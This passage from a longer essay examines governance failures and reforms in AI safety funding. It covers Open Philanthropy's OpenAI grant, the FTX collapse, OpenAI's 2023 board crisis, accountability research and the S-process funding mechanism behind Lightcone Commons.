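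Later directors couldn't even count on being told about important events. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. She said this didn't surprise her, because she was used to the board knowing little. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the whole board had expressed extreme concern about the launch. OpenAI was much larger by then, so a seat may have been worth more in 2017, when a director could learn most of what was going on by visiting every week.

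The weakness of the arrangement was visible in spring 2017, when Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, OpenAI must be getting something else from the deal. He thought it was getting Open Philanthropy's endorsement as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman may have been wrong about OpenAI's motives, but outcome bias can't have influenced his argument, because he wrote before anyone knew the outcome.

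Elon Musk relied on an informal understanding too. He gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he admitted no contract set the terms. He had trusted OpenAI's stated mission and its charter. He lost his lawsuit because he sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle whether a donor could enforce an understanding like his.

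A funder in Open Philanthropy's position could ask for written commitments, a right to certain information and the power to stop payments. OpenAI might have refused, since it didn't depend on the grant. The more realistic lesson is to estimate what a partnership would be worth if the other side stopped listening before deciding whether to go ahead. Open Philanthropy may have done this, since it described the grant as a small chance of very large impact. The advice would hold even if OpenAI had remained a cautious non-profit, because its caution would still have depended on its leaders' goodwill.

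Conflicts of interest are a separate problem. Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's close personal ties to OpenAI researchers, which is more than many funders would have done. But it wrote that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates for a partnership largely from its technical advisers' views, and two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. It didn't specify whose views it had relied on, though it had also consulted other AI companies and safety organisations.

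Disclosure lets readers discount a conflicted judgement, but the people who approve the grant may still rely on that judgement. Someone without those ties could have reviewed the case, with the power to reject it. Open Philanthropy later moved in this direction. Its conflict policy requires grant investigators to list family members, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors who might create a conflict, and to update the list at least once a year. They also face an extra layer of review. The 2017 decision already included disclosure, so the review is probably the more useful of the two.

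### Money that could disappear

Few charities could have discovered the fraud at FTX. Professional investors missed it, and the person who remembered warning people about Bankman-Fried in 2018 had worked inside his trading firm. Charities could have asked who audited FTX and who supervised its founder, but they might have received reassuring answers. They had far more control over how much they depended on his money.

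Bankman-Fried's giving could have collapsed even if he had committed no crime, because he had made his fortune in cryptocurrency and a long fall in prices could have wiped out much of it. Open Philanthropy had less to spend in 2022 because share prices had fallen. A charity that prepares for a fall in its donors' wealth is also partly protected if one of them turns out to have committed fraud.

Suppose a charity spends $2 million a year, gets 60% of it from one donor and keeps $1 million in reserve. If that donor stops giving, the reserve will cover the missing $1.2 million a year for ten months. If the donor supplied only 20%, the reserve would cover the gap for two and a half years. The charity's managers can do this arithmetic without knowing anything about the donor's honesty, though finding more donors takes time and may force them to turn down an easy gift.

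The Future Fund also promised grants before it had the money to pay them. Some grantees presumably hired staff or left jobs because of those promises. It is safer for a donor to transfer money to a foundation first and for the foundation to promise only what it holds. Part of the wealth behind Open Philanthropy was already in foundations when FTX collapsed. But even money a charity already holds may not be safe if it came from a company that later went bankrupt. Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for several EA organisations, agreed to return its FTX donations.

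The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, investigated Effective Ventures after FTX collapsed. Its *Charity Inquiry* found that the trustees had taken appropriate steps to protect the charity's funds. But two trustees also had roles at FTX's foundation, and Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* reports that it was sometimes unclear which organisation they were acting for. The charity kept both out of decisions about the bankruptcy, and they later resigned.

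The regulator also found that the trustees had no formal process for identifying conflicts of interest, according to SystemTek's *Charity Commission concludes its inquiry into charity* (2024). It found no evidence that they had mismanaged any. The lesson doesn't depend on the result, because the charity needed a process whether or not the lack of one had done any harm.

The Future Fund had similar overlaps. MacAskill was an adviser to the fund, and *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023) lists $14 million that it had committed to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which Crary calls his main organisation, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised. About $7 million more went to fellowships, prizes and similar projects at organisations connected to him. Overlap of this kind means that someone else should decide on the grants, but it doesn't prove favouritism, because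 a young field has few experienced people and they tend to have several roles.

According to a list on Longterm Wiki, Effective Ventures hired new chief executives, changed its boards, reformed its finances, checked donors more thoroughly, and improved its policies on conflicts and whistleblowing. It also began to shut itself down, as part of a plan to decentralise its projects. The list also includes a restrictive communications policy. Staying quiet during an official inquiry may have been prudent, but it wouldn't have helped the charity choose its donors.

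Avoiding strange ideas would not have protected charities from Bankman-Fried either. In early 2022 he was a famous businessman, and taking his money was easy to justify to outsiders. A charity that responded to his fraud by dropping research on digital minds would be just as likely as before to accept money from the next respectable-looking fraudster.

### Reasons, records and preparation

According to OpenAI's summary of the review, WilmerHale concluded that the directors' public complaint about Altman's candour accurately described why they removed him. The firm also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances.

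Employees and investors wanted to know what Altman had done, and the board's one accurate sentence did not tell them. Without examples, people guessed, and some guessed that effective altruists had staged a coup to slow down AI. The AI safety movement therefore took much of the blame for a decision that, according to WilmerHale, had not been about product safety. Toner did think Altman's behaviour made it harder for the board to oversee the company, which could have affected safety later. The directors could have prepared a longer statement, even though it might not have changed many minds.

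They also had a weak factual record. Ilya Sutskever described how he assembled it in his October 2025 testimony (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). After he discussed his concerns with the independent directors, they asked him for supporting screenshots, and he wrote a 52-page memo. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever also repeated a claim about why Altman had left an earlier job, which Murati told him she had heard from another executive. He never checked it with that executive.

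When a lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to people named in the memo, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him. He had believed Murati completely. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand information should lead to further investigation. The memo suggested people the directors might want to talk to, but he didn't know whether they had.

Toner's testimony supports this. Field and Lopatto (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, looked at their personnel files, or consulted Microsoft or any other investor. According to Lopatto (2026), Altman testified that he told the board it was "a terrible way to execute" the decision.

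Murati's position shows why the directors needed to do more checking. She had supplied much of the evidence, and in 2026 she still testified that Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another. Yet she wanted him back after the firing because she thought OpenAI might fall apart and didn't trust the board's process. Directors who rely heavily on one witness need to know whether that person will support them in public.

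Sutskever blamed the rush on the directors' inexperience. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal. The directors also seem not to have agreed on what they would do if the company began to collapse. In Sutskever's account, executives warned them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever thought it definitely would not be. The directors should have settled that question before firing Altman, because the staff's threat to leave would work only if the directors weren't prepared to lose the company.

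Over the weekend after the firing, the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Toner testified that a merger was worth considering among several difficult options, and Sutskever recalled that she was the most supportive director. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about the personal ties between Open Philanthropy, where Toner had once worked, and Anthropic's leaders. Nothing he said shows that these ties affected the decision to remove Altman, but the directors could have foreseen that a merger would look like a conflict of interest.

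The directors had some reason for secrecy. Sutskever thought Altman would make the discussions disappear if he saw the memo, so he didn't send it to him. He used a disappearing email because he was afraid the memo would leak. He had also considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. A long inquiry might have given Altman time to win over a director or remove one.

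Microsoft might have warned Altman if the board had consulted it, which weakens the advice to consult investors. After the firing, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, tried to make sure that Altman and Brockman would join him there and not start a competitor. Even a well-prepared board might have lost with an investor offering to take in OpenAI's leaders. But the directors could have spoken to the people who already knew about the complaints, written a fuller explanation, and planned for a revolt without alerting Microsoft or Altman. They would have needed to do these things even if the staff had accepted the decision quietly, because the staff's acceptance would have hidden the weaknesses in the board's evidence without correcting them.

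OpenAI had an interest in how people saw the review, and O'Brien and Hadero reported that the company didn't release WilmerHale's full report. Zilis, whom Musk's lawyers were representing, testified that she was concerned because she believed the firm had not told the public what really happened. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging the firm's conclusion that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The findings about haste are more reliable, because Toner and Sutskever, who both took part in removing him, largely confirmed them under oath.

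### Which reforms people made

| What went wrong | Reform that fits | Defensive substitute | What has happened since |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy paid for influence it couldn't enforce | Agree on written terms, or value the partnership without them | Never deal with AI companies | Hardly tested, since the companies no longer need donors' money |
| People with close ties to OpenAI helped shape the grant | Give an independent reviewer the power to say no | Avoid advisers who know the field well | Open Philanthropy added yearly disclosure and extra review |
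| Charities relied on one fortune and on unpaid promises | Find more donors, keep reserves, promise only money in hand | Drop strange projects | More donors have appeared, but AI safety still relies heavily on Good Ventures |
| Trustees had unclear roles and no formal conflict process | Check donors, separate roles, record conflicts | Drop the EA label | Effective Ventures changed its policies and began to close |
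| Directors hadn't checked their evidence or planned for a revolt | Verify claims, prepare reasons, plan for staff and investors | Keep safety advocates off company boards | OpenAI changed some of its rules, but its board's independence is still in doubt |

Most of the defensive substitutes are easier than the reforms. An organisation can drop an embarrassing topic or label in an afternoon, and outsiders will notice. Finding three more large donors may take years, and few people will ever hear about a good conflict policy.

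After the board crisis, OpenAI introduced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and more board committees. It also appointed three directors who had run or advised large organisations. An executive with Sutskever's concerns could now use the hotline, and more experienced directors might be less likely to rush. But neither change would help much if staff and a major investor refused to accept a chief executive's removal.

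Governments can enforce conditions that donors can't. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached oversight conditions to their approval of OpenAI's new corporate structure, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. They also acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence, which some philanthropic leaders still have.

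### The complaint that the field learned too little

In 2023, after FTX collapsed, Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism, Ozzie Gooen of a small research institute and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy ran a project to work out which reforms effective altruist organisations needed. Wise's *Project on organizational reforms in EA* reports that she interviewed about 20 people in six countries, including people with experience on boards and experts on whistleblowing. She also read and catalogued nearly all the previous year's posts and comments about reform on the movement's main forum.

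*2023 project on reforms in EA*, by Wise, Gooen and Donald, lists the project's output as advice for boards, work on conflict-of-interest policies for grantmakers, and a guide to whistleblowing. The project could recommend these things but could not make anyone adopt them. On 9 November 2023, eight days before OpenAI's board fired Altman, *Further possible projects on EA reform* (Wise and Gooen, 2023) listed other ideas, most of which nobody had yet taken up.

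An unfinished list doesn't prove negligence, since the organisers disagreed about which ideas were valuable, and some may not have been worth doing. But two of the three organisers worked for organisations that the reforms might affect, and one outsider who welcomed the effort worried about how such projects were being run. An independent group might have put more pressure on the main funder.

Another forum writer wanted the people behind the OpenAI grant to face consequences, arguing that people who face none for terrible decisions have nothing at stake. The writer also argued that independent reviewers should re-examine every major decision in which Karnofsky or Christiano had taken part. The arithmetic above doesn't justify this much suspicion after one grant, particularly one whose reasoning was public. An independent review could still be useful if it also covered the decisions that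 turned out well. Reviewers who looked only at the failures would probably find mistakes in all of them and conclude that those mistakes caused the failures.

The complaints that the field learned too little and that it became too cautious can both be true. For example, a funder can refuse to support research on digital minds, which may seem timid, and still set no limit on how much its grantees depend on its funding, which may seem careless.

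### A fault in the ideas

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School for Social Research, criticizes longtermism and effective altruism, the movement it grew out of. She thinks better governance would not address the main problem. In her 2023 essay, she called the usual criticism of the movement's ties to FTX correct but "desperately incomplete".

Crary argues that effective altruists try to measure wellbeing from a detached point of view, as if they could compare every life on a single scale. She thinks people can't recognise many injustices that way, because they need to understand the history and institutions that produced them. Effective altruists therefore prefer projects with measurable results to movements that want to change the economic system. This makes their ideas attractive to people who became rich under that system, and Crary thinks it exposed the movement to corruption.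 She argues that longtermists make matters worse by giving so much weight to trillions of possible future people that present suffering looks unimportant.

In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a talk from April 2026, Crary extended this argument to AI companies. She said longtermists help the companies present the race to build artificial general intelligence as philanthropy, and so distract from the harm AI is doing now. She proposed keeping private money out of journalism, politics and education, and protecting the parts of universities that study society historically and culturally.

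The 2017 grant gives her account some support, since Open Philanthropy backed OpenAI partly because it expected the company to be very important. But her account doesn't fit the whole field. Muehlhauser wants his grantees to criticise the companies more, and OpenAI subpoenaed AI safety groups, which would be odd if those groups were shielding it from criticism.

Crary's criticism meets the conditions for a real lesson better than much of what people wrote about FTX. Critics had been making similar objections since effective altruism began, and she would presumably still make them if Bankman-Fried had been honest and FTX were still in business. She also names practices to change. If she is right, a charity with many donors and an excellent board could still be doing the wrong work.

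For the same reason, the collapse of FTX adds little support to Crary's view. Fraudsters also give to hospitals, universities and museums, and few people blame the ideas behind those institutions. The collapse would be strong evidence against longtermism or effective altruism if donors who held these beliefs were much more likely than other rich donors to commit fraud, but one fraud among a handful of very large donors is too small a sample to show whether the beliefs made fraud more likely. Bankman-Fried's case is still a reason to take seriously Crary's warning that longtermists have too few safeguards against justifying terrible acts by their benefits. Karnofsky wrote during the collapse that he disliked such reasoning and that fraud was not justified even if it raised huge sums for good causes.

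## Ways to judge and fund risky work without punishing bad luck

Grant officers who control millions of dollars have to answer to somebody, but judging them by whether their grants worked scares them away from good gambles. A funder can instead judge how they reached their decisions. It can also spread decisions among enough people that one person's fear can't stop a project.

### Answering for the decision or for the result

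Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people must justify how they decided, from outcome accountability, where they answer for what happened. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research on both and finds that accountability often doesn't improve people's thinking. People who know what their audience believes tend to shift towards that view, and people who have already committed themselves look for justifications.

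Accountability reliably produced careful, self-critical thinking only under narrow conditions. The audience had to have a legitimate reason to ask, know the subject reasonably well, and care about accuracy and about the process more than the result. People had to learn that they would be accountable before they made up their minds, and they had to be unsure what the audience thought. That last condition is a problem for a foundation with one main donor, because its staff usually have a good idea of what the donor likes.

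In *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992), students acted as managers at a beer company. They put marketing money behind one of two products, then learned it was doing badly. Those who expected to be judged on how they decided put less additional money into the failing product. So a grant officer who needs a good result can waste money by renewing bad grants as well as by refusing risky ones, because renewal delays the point at which anyone calls a grant a failure.

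Later experiments were less favourable to process accountability. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people predicted a quantity from several clues. People who had to justify their process did better when the effects of the clues could be added together. This advantage disappeared when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Having to explain a judgement encourages people to break it into parts, which helps only if they can weigh the parts separately. With unusual grants they often can't, because a strange research plan may be worthless from most applicants but excellent from someone who has spent years on the problem.

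Chang, Atanasov and colleagues ran the largest experiment, reported in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017). They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be held accountable for their reasoning, for outcomes (the accuracy of their forecasts), for both or for neither. Forecasters accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those accountable for reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge. Forecasters accountable for both showed some of each benefit.

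Forecasters in a tournament answer many questions and find out within months whether they were right. A grant officer may approve 20 projects a year and wait a decade to learn whether any of them mattered. It therefore makes more sense to judge officers by the results of short-range predictions, such as a 60% chance that a new team will publish a working tool within a year. An officer whose 60% predictions come true about 60% of the time deserves some trust on the long shots, though predicting a hiring date is easier than predicting whether a research field will matter.

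### When the process becomes the job

An officer who will be judged on process can protect themselves by completing every required step, whether or not it improves the decision. These steps can become demanding, as they did at Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Mowshowitz, an evaluator in the fund's 2026 round, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that evaluators had more than 200 applications to consider, even after a first filter, and were expected to spend about 30 hours. That is about nine minutes per application, before subtracting time for discussion.

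Mowshowitz again spent more than 30 hours on the round, but he thought the procedure was breaking down, partly because evaluators had to deal with every application several times, which he found fairly unproductive. These steps were presumably meant to ensure that no applicant was overlooked, but with 200 applicants, they took time away from the difficult cases.

Evaluators may mistake optional guidance for a rule. In the comments on Habryka's announcement of Lightcone Commons, someone familiar with the fund's process described a checklist of seven features that had made evaluators' notes useful in the past, which an AI tool used to suggest improvements. The commenter said the checklist was only a nudge, but could see how an evaluator might have taken it for the required way to judge a proposal.

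A small AI safety funder uses a less thorough method. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (corrigibility means an AI system lets people correct it) sorts proposals into obvious rejections, obviously promising ones, mediocre ones, and ones that might be either very promising or a trick. The funder thinks only the last group deserves much time. This puts the effort where more checking is most likely to change the decision, but an auditor would fault the funder for treating applicants unequally, and the method could miss good projects that look mediocre at first.

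### What hits-based giving asks of a judge

In April 2016, about a year before the OpenAI grant, Karnofsky set out Open Philanthropy's approach to risk in *Hits-based Giving*. He was open to funding work with more than a 90% chance of failure if the possible benefit was large enough. As in venture capital, a few enormous successes would make up for many failures. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's early support for the research behind the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poor countries.

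Karnofsky argued that a funder looking for hits can't insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, because a project with both has probably attracted other money already. It also has to accept sometimes looking overconfident and poorly informed. He wanted few people to have to approve a decision, since a bold idea seldom survives a large committee. He also chose not to make avoiding conflicts of interest an extremely high priority, because the people who know a field best tend to have ties within it. His position on conflicts of interest is the weakest part of the argument, because an independent review needn't make a funder less bold.

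A recent example comes from outside AI. The Jones Act requires ships carrying goods between American ports to be built in the United States, which makes such shipping expensive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, reproduces a calculation by Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving, who reckoned that under the funder's current standard for global health and wellbeing grants, it would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of getting the law repealed ten years early. The standard is 1,000 units of benefit per dollar, so repeal would have to be worth about 170 billion units. (The calculation appeared in a fundraising letter from Balsa Research, a group Mowshowitz works with that campaigns against the law.)

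A funder that made 100 independent grants with those odds would spend $170 million and have a 37% chance of no successes. If its officers had overestimated the odds tenfold, that chance would be 90%. A hundred failures should therefore make people somewhat more suspicious of the officers, but good officers would often have the same record. Judging a whole portfolio by its results is fairer than judging one grant, but telling good officers from bad ones this way can still take more grants than most officers will ever make.

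Whoever judges the failures therefore needs to see what the officer wrote beforehand, including the estimated chance of success, the best argument against the grant, and the signs that would show it was going wrong. They should read the same records for some of the successes, so that lucky officers have to explain careless decisions too. Officers can also use the expectation that most grants will fail to excuse any failure, so they should say in advance what would count as one.

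A low chance of success doesn't excuse harm either. When a research project achieves nothing, the funder loses the grant money and the good it could have done elsewhere. If the project damages other people's work or helps create a dangerous technology, the loss could be much larger, and the grant officer has to estimate it separately. Critics of the OpenAI grant think it increased the danger from AI, so pointing out that most risky projects fail doesn't address their objection.

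Some funders review past grants to identify their biggest successes. Manifund, which lets part-time regrantors distribute other donors' money, asked an AI system to rank its past regrants and used the ranking to help choose its "top hits". For one of them, *Regranting in 2026* (2026) estimates an about tenfold return, based on an estimated $20 million that the funded organisation later raised from investors. Rewarding regrantors for such successes could make them bolder. But investors may back a company because it looks profitable, so the figure is weak evidence that the grant made AI safer. It is also impossible to tell from a list of hits whether a regrantor was skilled or lucky, though Manifund also lets readers look through all its regrants.

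### How the S-process works

The S-process lets a project get money without convincing a whole committee. The Survival and Flourishing Fund developed it, and since July 2026 Habryka's Lightcone Commons has offered a version of it to more donors.

Evaluators first estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each project. One evaluator might think that the first $100,000 for Project Alpha would do 10 units of good per dollar, because it would let a researcher start work, and that further money would do 4 units per dollar. The same evaluator might value the first $200,000 for Project Beta at 6 units per dollar. With $250,000 to give, this evaluator would give Alpha $100,000 and Beta $150,000. With $400,000, they would give Alpha the first $100,000, Beta the next $200,000, and Alpha the last $100,000.

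At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, several evaluators rate funding opportunities. An algorithm then gives them turns, and on each turn some money goes to the opportunity that the evaluator rates highest at that point. The evaluators look at the provisional results, vote on what to discuss, argue, and revise their ratings until the last meeting.

Donors then make a similar judgement about the evaluators. In Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), a donor might back one evaluator until that evaluator's remaining recommendations are no better than the next evaluator's, and then fund both. Donors can also choose projects themselves or bring their own evaluators.

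When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. Suppose one donor is giving $6 million and another $2 million. The larger donor wants a project to have $150,000, and the smaller donor wants it to have $100,000. They split the first $100,000, with the larger donor paying $75,000 and the smaller donor $25,000. The larger donor pays the remaining $50,000. If anyone changes their allocation, the others can change theirs too. The round ends when everyone approves their final grants. Donors then have two months to pay, and Lightcone Commons bars anyone who doesn't.

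Nobody can block a grant that someone else wants to make. An odd project with one enthusiastic evaluator can get money even if the others dislike it, as long as a donor trusts that evaluator. In a committee that averaged its members' scores, the project would probably lose to one that everyone found acceptable.

Habryka also removed several of the fund's requirements, so evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application. He expects them to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and 20 to 30 hours in each later round. Some donors can give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If the evaluators later fund the same project, part of that funding goes back into the budget. Habryka encourages donors to give bigger budgets to people whose grants the evaluators rate highly, and to partly repay those whose grants almost qualified.

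Judging funding decisions by whether other evaluators agree with them rewards good judgement without a ten-year wait for results, but it could encourage people to fund whatever the evaluators already like. Partial repayment for near misses reduces that incentive without removing it.

### Who watches the evaluators

By default, every donor and evaluator on the platform can see an evaluator's ranking, and Habryka encourages evaluators to explain their rankings and debate one another. This fits much of what Lerner and Tetlock recommend, because the audience is well informed and looks at the reasoning before anyone knows the result. It fits less well with their recommendation that the audience's views be unknown, because Tallinn has published his priorities and an evaluator who wants to direct his money can read them.

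Evaluators also have a financial reason to please donors, since they earn 2% of the money given on their recommendations, or $60,000 for directing $3 million. An evaluator who recommends a grant that later embarrasses a donor may lose that donor's business. The platform lets evaluators use pseudonyms, which would reduce their fear of public blame, but Habryka expects donors to trust pseudonymous evaluators with less money.

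According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, donors and evaluators can each choose whether to publish their decisions, so outsiders may not see them. Privacy might make donors and evaluators braver, but it also makes favouritism harder for applicants and critics to detect.

Many overlaps need watching. Habryka runs the platform, personally chooses most of the evaluators and is one himself. His staff also rate every application before the evaluators read it, and one reader asked how much these ratings would affect who gets money. Caleb Parikh is an evaluator and runs two of the funds that planned to contribute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also an evaluator, was on a list Habryka made in 2024 of people he thought Open Philanthropy would no longer fund.

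The announcement listed Moskovitz as tentatively planning to give about $5 million in the first round, and $10 million over the first year if that round went well. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others gave as much. Together they accounted for about three-fifths of the money listed. Donors could change their plans until the end, so the list shows only what they planned to give.

Habryka had promised recommendations by about 23 October, and by mid-November Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were decided. Donors had two months to pay, so some may still have been sending money in early December. It is much too early to know whether the projects will succeed, but the choices can already show whether evaluators supported work that other funders had refused.

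Mowshowitz expects new donors who don't use something like this to put much of their money into "legible, safe choices", or into cautious regranting organisations that all make similar mistakes. He is one of the platform's paid evaluators, so he has an interest in it. His warning about regranting still makes sense, because another organisation won't make bolder choices with the money if its staff fear the same critics.

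### The donor still gets the blame

Moskovitz doubts that delegation protects the original donor. In the 2024 debate about Good Ventures' withdrawal from unusual causes, a reader suggested that it give an independent regranter a single large sum as an endowment. If the regranter funded something strange, Good Ventures could say it had no control over the decision. Moskovitz replied that his staff had already talked him out of the same idea.

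His example was the 2019 grant that led people in San Francisco to know him as a backer of the city's district attorney, Chesa Boudin. He concluded that people would hold him responsible for whatever followed from his grants, no matter who made the decisions in between.

The Boudin case suggests that an endowment could leave a donor more exposed to blame, although one local political fight can't show how the public would treat every independent fund. The association with Boudin came from a grantee's later actions, and an endowed regranter might make decisions for decades that the donor couldn't influence. Even critics who understand that the donor had no control may ask why he gave it up.

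Habryka agreed that Good Ventures' reputation would still be at risk. He also disliked adding layers between a donor and a project to hide the connection, because he thought it damaged trust. He had advocated an endowment for a different reason, to create another funder with its own judgement, but by then he thought it was too late. Moskovitz said he might come back to the idea in some years if there turned out to be no other way to get a real variety of funders.

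Lightcone Commons gives Moskovitz more control than an endowment would. He can choose whose judgement to back, restrict what his money pays for, or leave before a round ends, so evaluators are less independent. An endowed regranter can offend its donor and still make grants the following year, but an evaluator on the platform has to keep some funder's confidence from one round to the next. If Moskovitz left, evaluators would have about $5 million less to direct.

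The platform may still reduce the other burdens he complained about. Habryka estimates that a donor who already trusts an evaluator might need only two or three hours for a round, while one who wants to choose the projects personally should allow about 50. Donors who share the cost of a project can also help explain and defend it. But a journalist can still truthfully write that Moskovitz paid for it, even if his share was small.

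### More donors, and more ways to make a mistake

Several independent donors can widen the range of what gets funded even if each still fears blame, because an odd project needs only one willing donor. For example, Habryka says Tallinn's giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported longevity research and advocacy to give rivers legal rights, as well as a great deal of AI safety work.

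The same freedom helps harmful projects. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If many well-meaning people can each take an action on their own, the one who goes ahead will tend to be the one who most overestimates its value, and the others can't prevent it by holding back.

Suppose that each donor would accept 30% of good but odd projects and 5% of harmful ones, and that they all decide independently.

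| Who has to agree | Good but odd projects funded | Harmful projects funded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The only donor | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of three donors | 66% | 14% |
| Any one of five donors | 83% | 23% |
| Any one of ten donors | 97% | 40% |
| Any two of five donors | 47% | 2% |
| All five donors | 0.2% | Almost none |

With these numbers, going from one donor to three adds 36 percentage points to the share of good projects funded and 9 to the share of harmful ones. Going from five to ten adds 14 points for good projects and 17 for harmful ones. Adding donors is therefore most valuable when a field has very few, as AI safety has had for most of its history. How much harm is tolerable depends on how many dangerous proposals there are and how much damage each could do.

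Giving each of the five donors a veto would prevent almost all of the harmful grants, but also almost all of the good unusual ones. Requiring any two of the five to agree prevents more of the harmful grants and funds more of the good unusual ones than a single donor would. This works only if the donors judge independently. Five donors who read the same newspapers and fear the same critics, or who rely on the same evaluator, may behave more like one.

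FTX's funding is an obvious warning for funders of risky work. One participant in the 2024 debate thought a major harm of the FTX period was how quickly money reached projects that looked bad, and in this person's view often were, which hurt the reputations of effective altruism and Open Philanthropy. The same person pointed out that refusing to fund a project didn't stop people from associating it with effective altruism. News articles still described Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference venue, as an effective altruist venue even if Open Philanthropy avoided funding it.

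Lightcone Commons relies on persuasion to stop a bad project. An evaluator who thinks a proposal is dangerous can write a warning for all the donors to read, but can't stop another donor from funding the proposal. Habryka can refuse to process a grant through the platform's own non-profit or company, but the donor could send the money directly. Warnings should work well when the enthusiastic donor has missed something, but they will work badly when that donor has heard the objection and disagrees, or when the evaluator has shown the warning to only a few people.

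Donors could agree to seek a second backer only when an evaluator has warned of serious harm to others. A project that merely looked strange would still need only one supporter. The rule would work only if evaluators kept these two objections separate, and an evaluator who fears bad publicity can easily describe an embarrassing project as dangerous. Asking evaluators to write down who would be harmed, and how, would make that harder.
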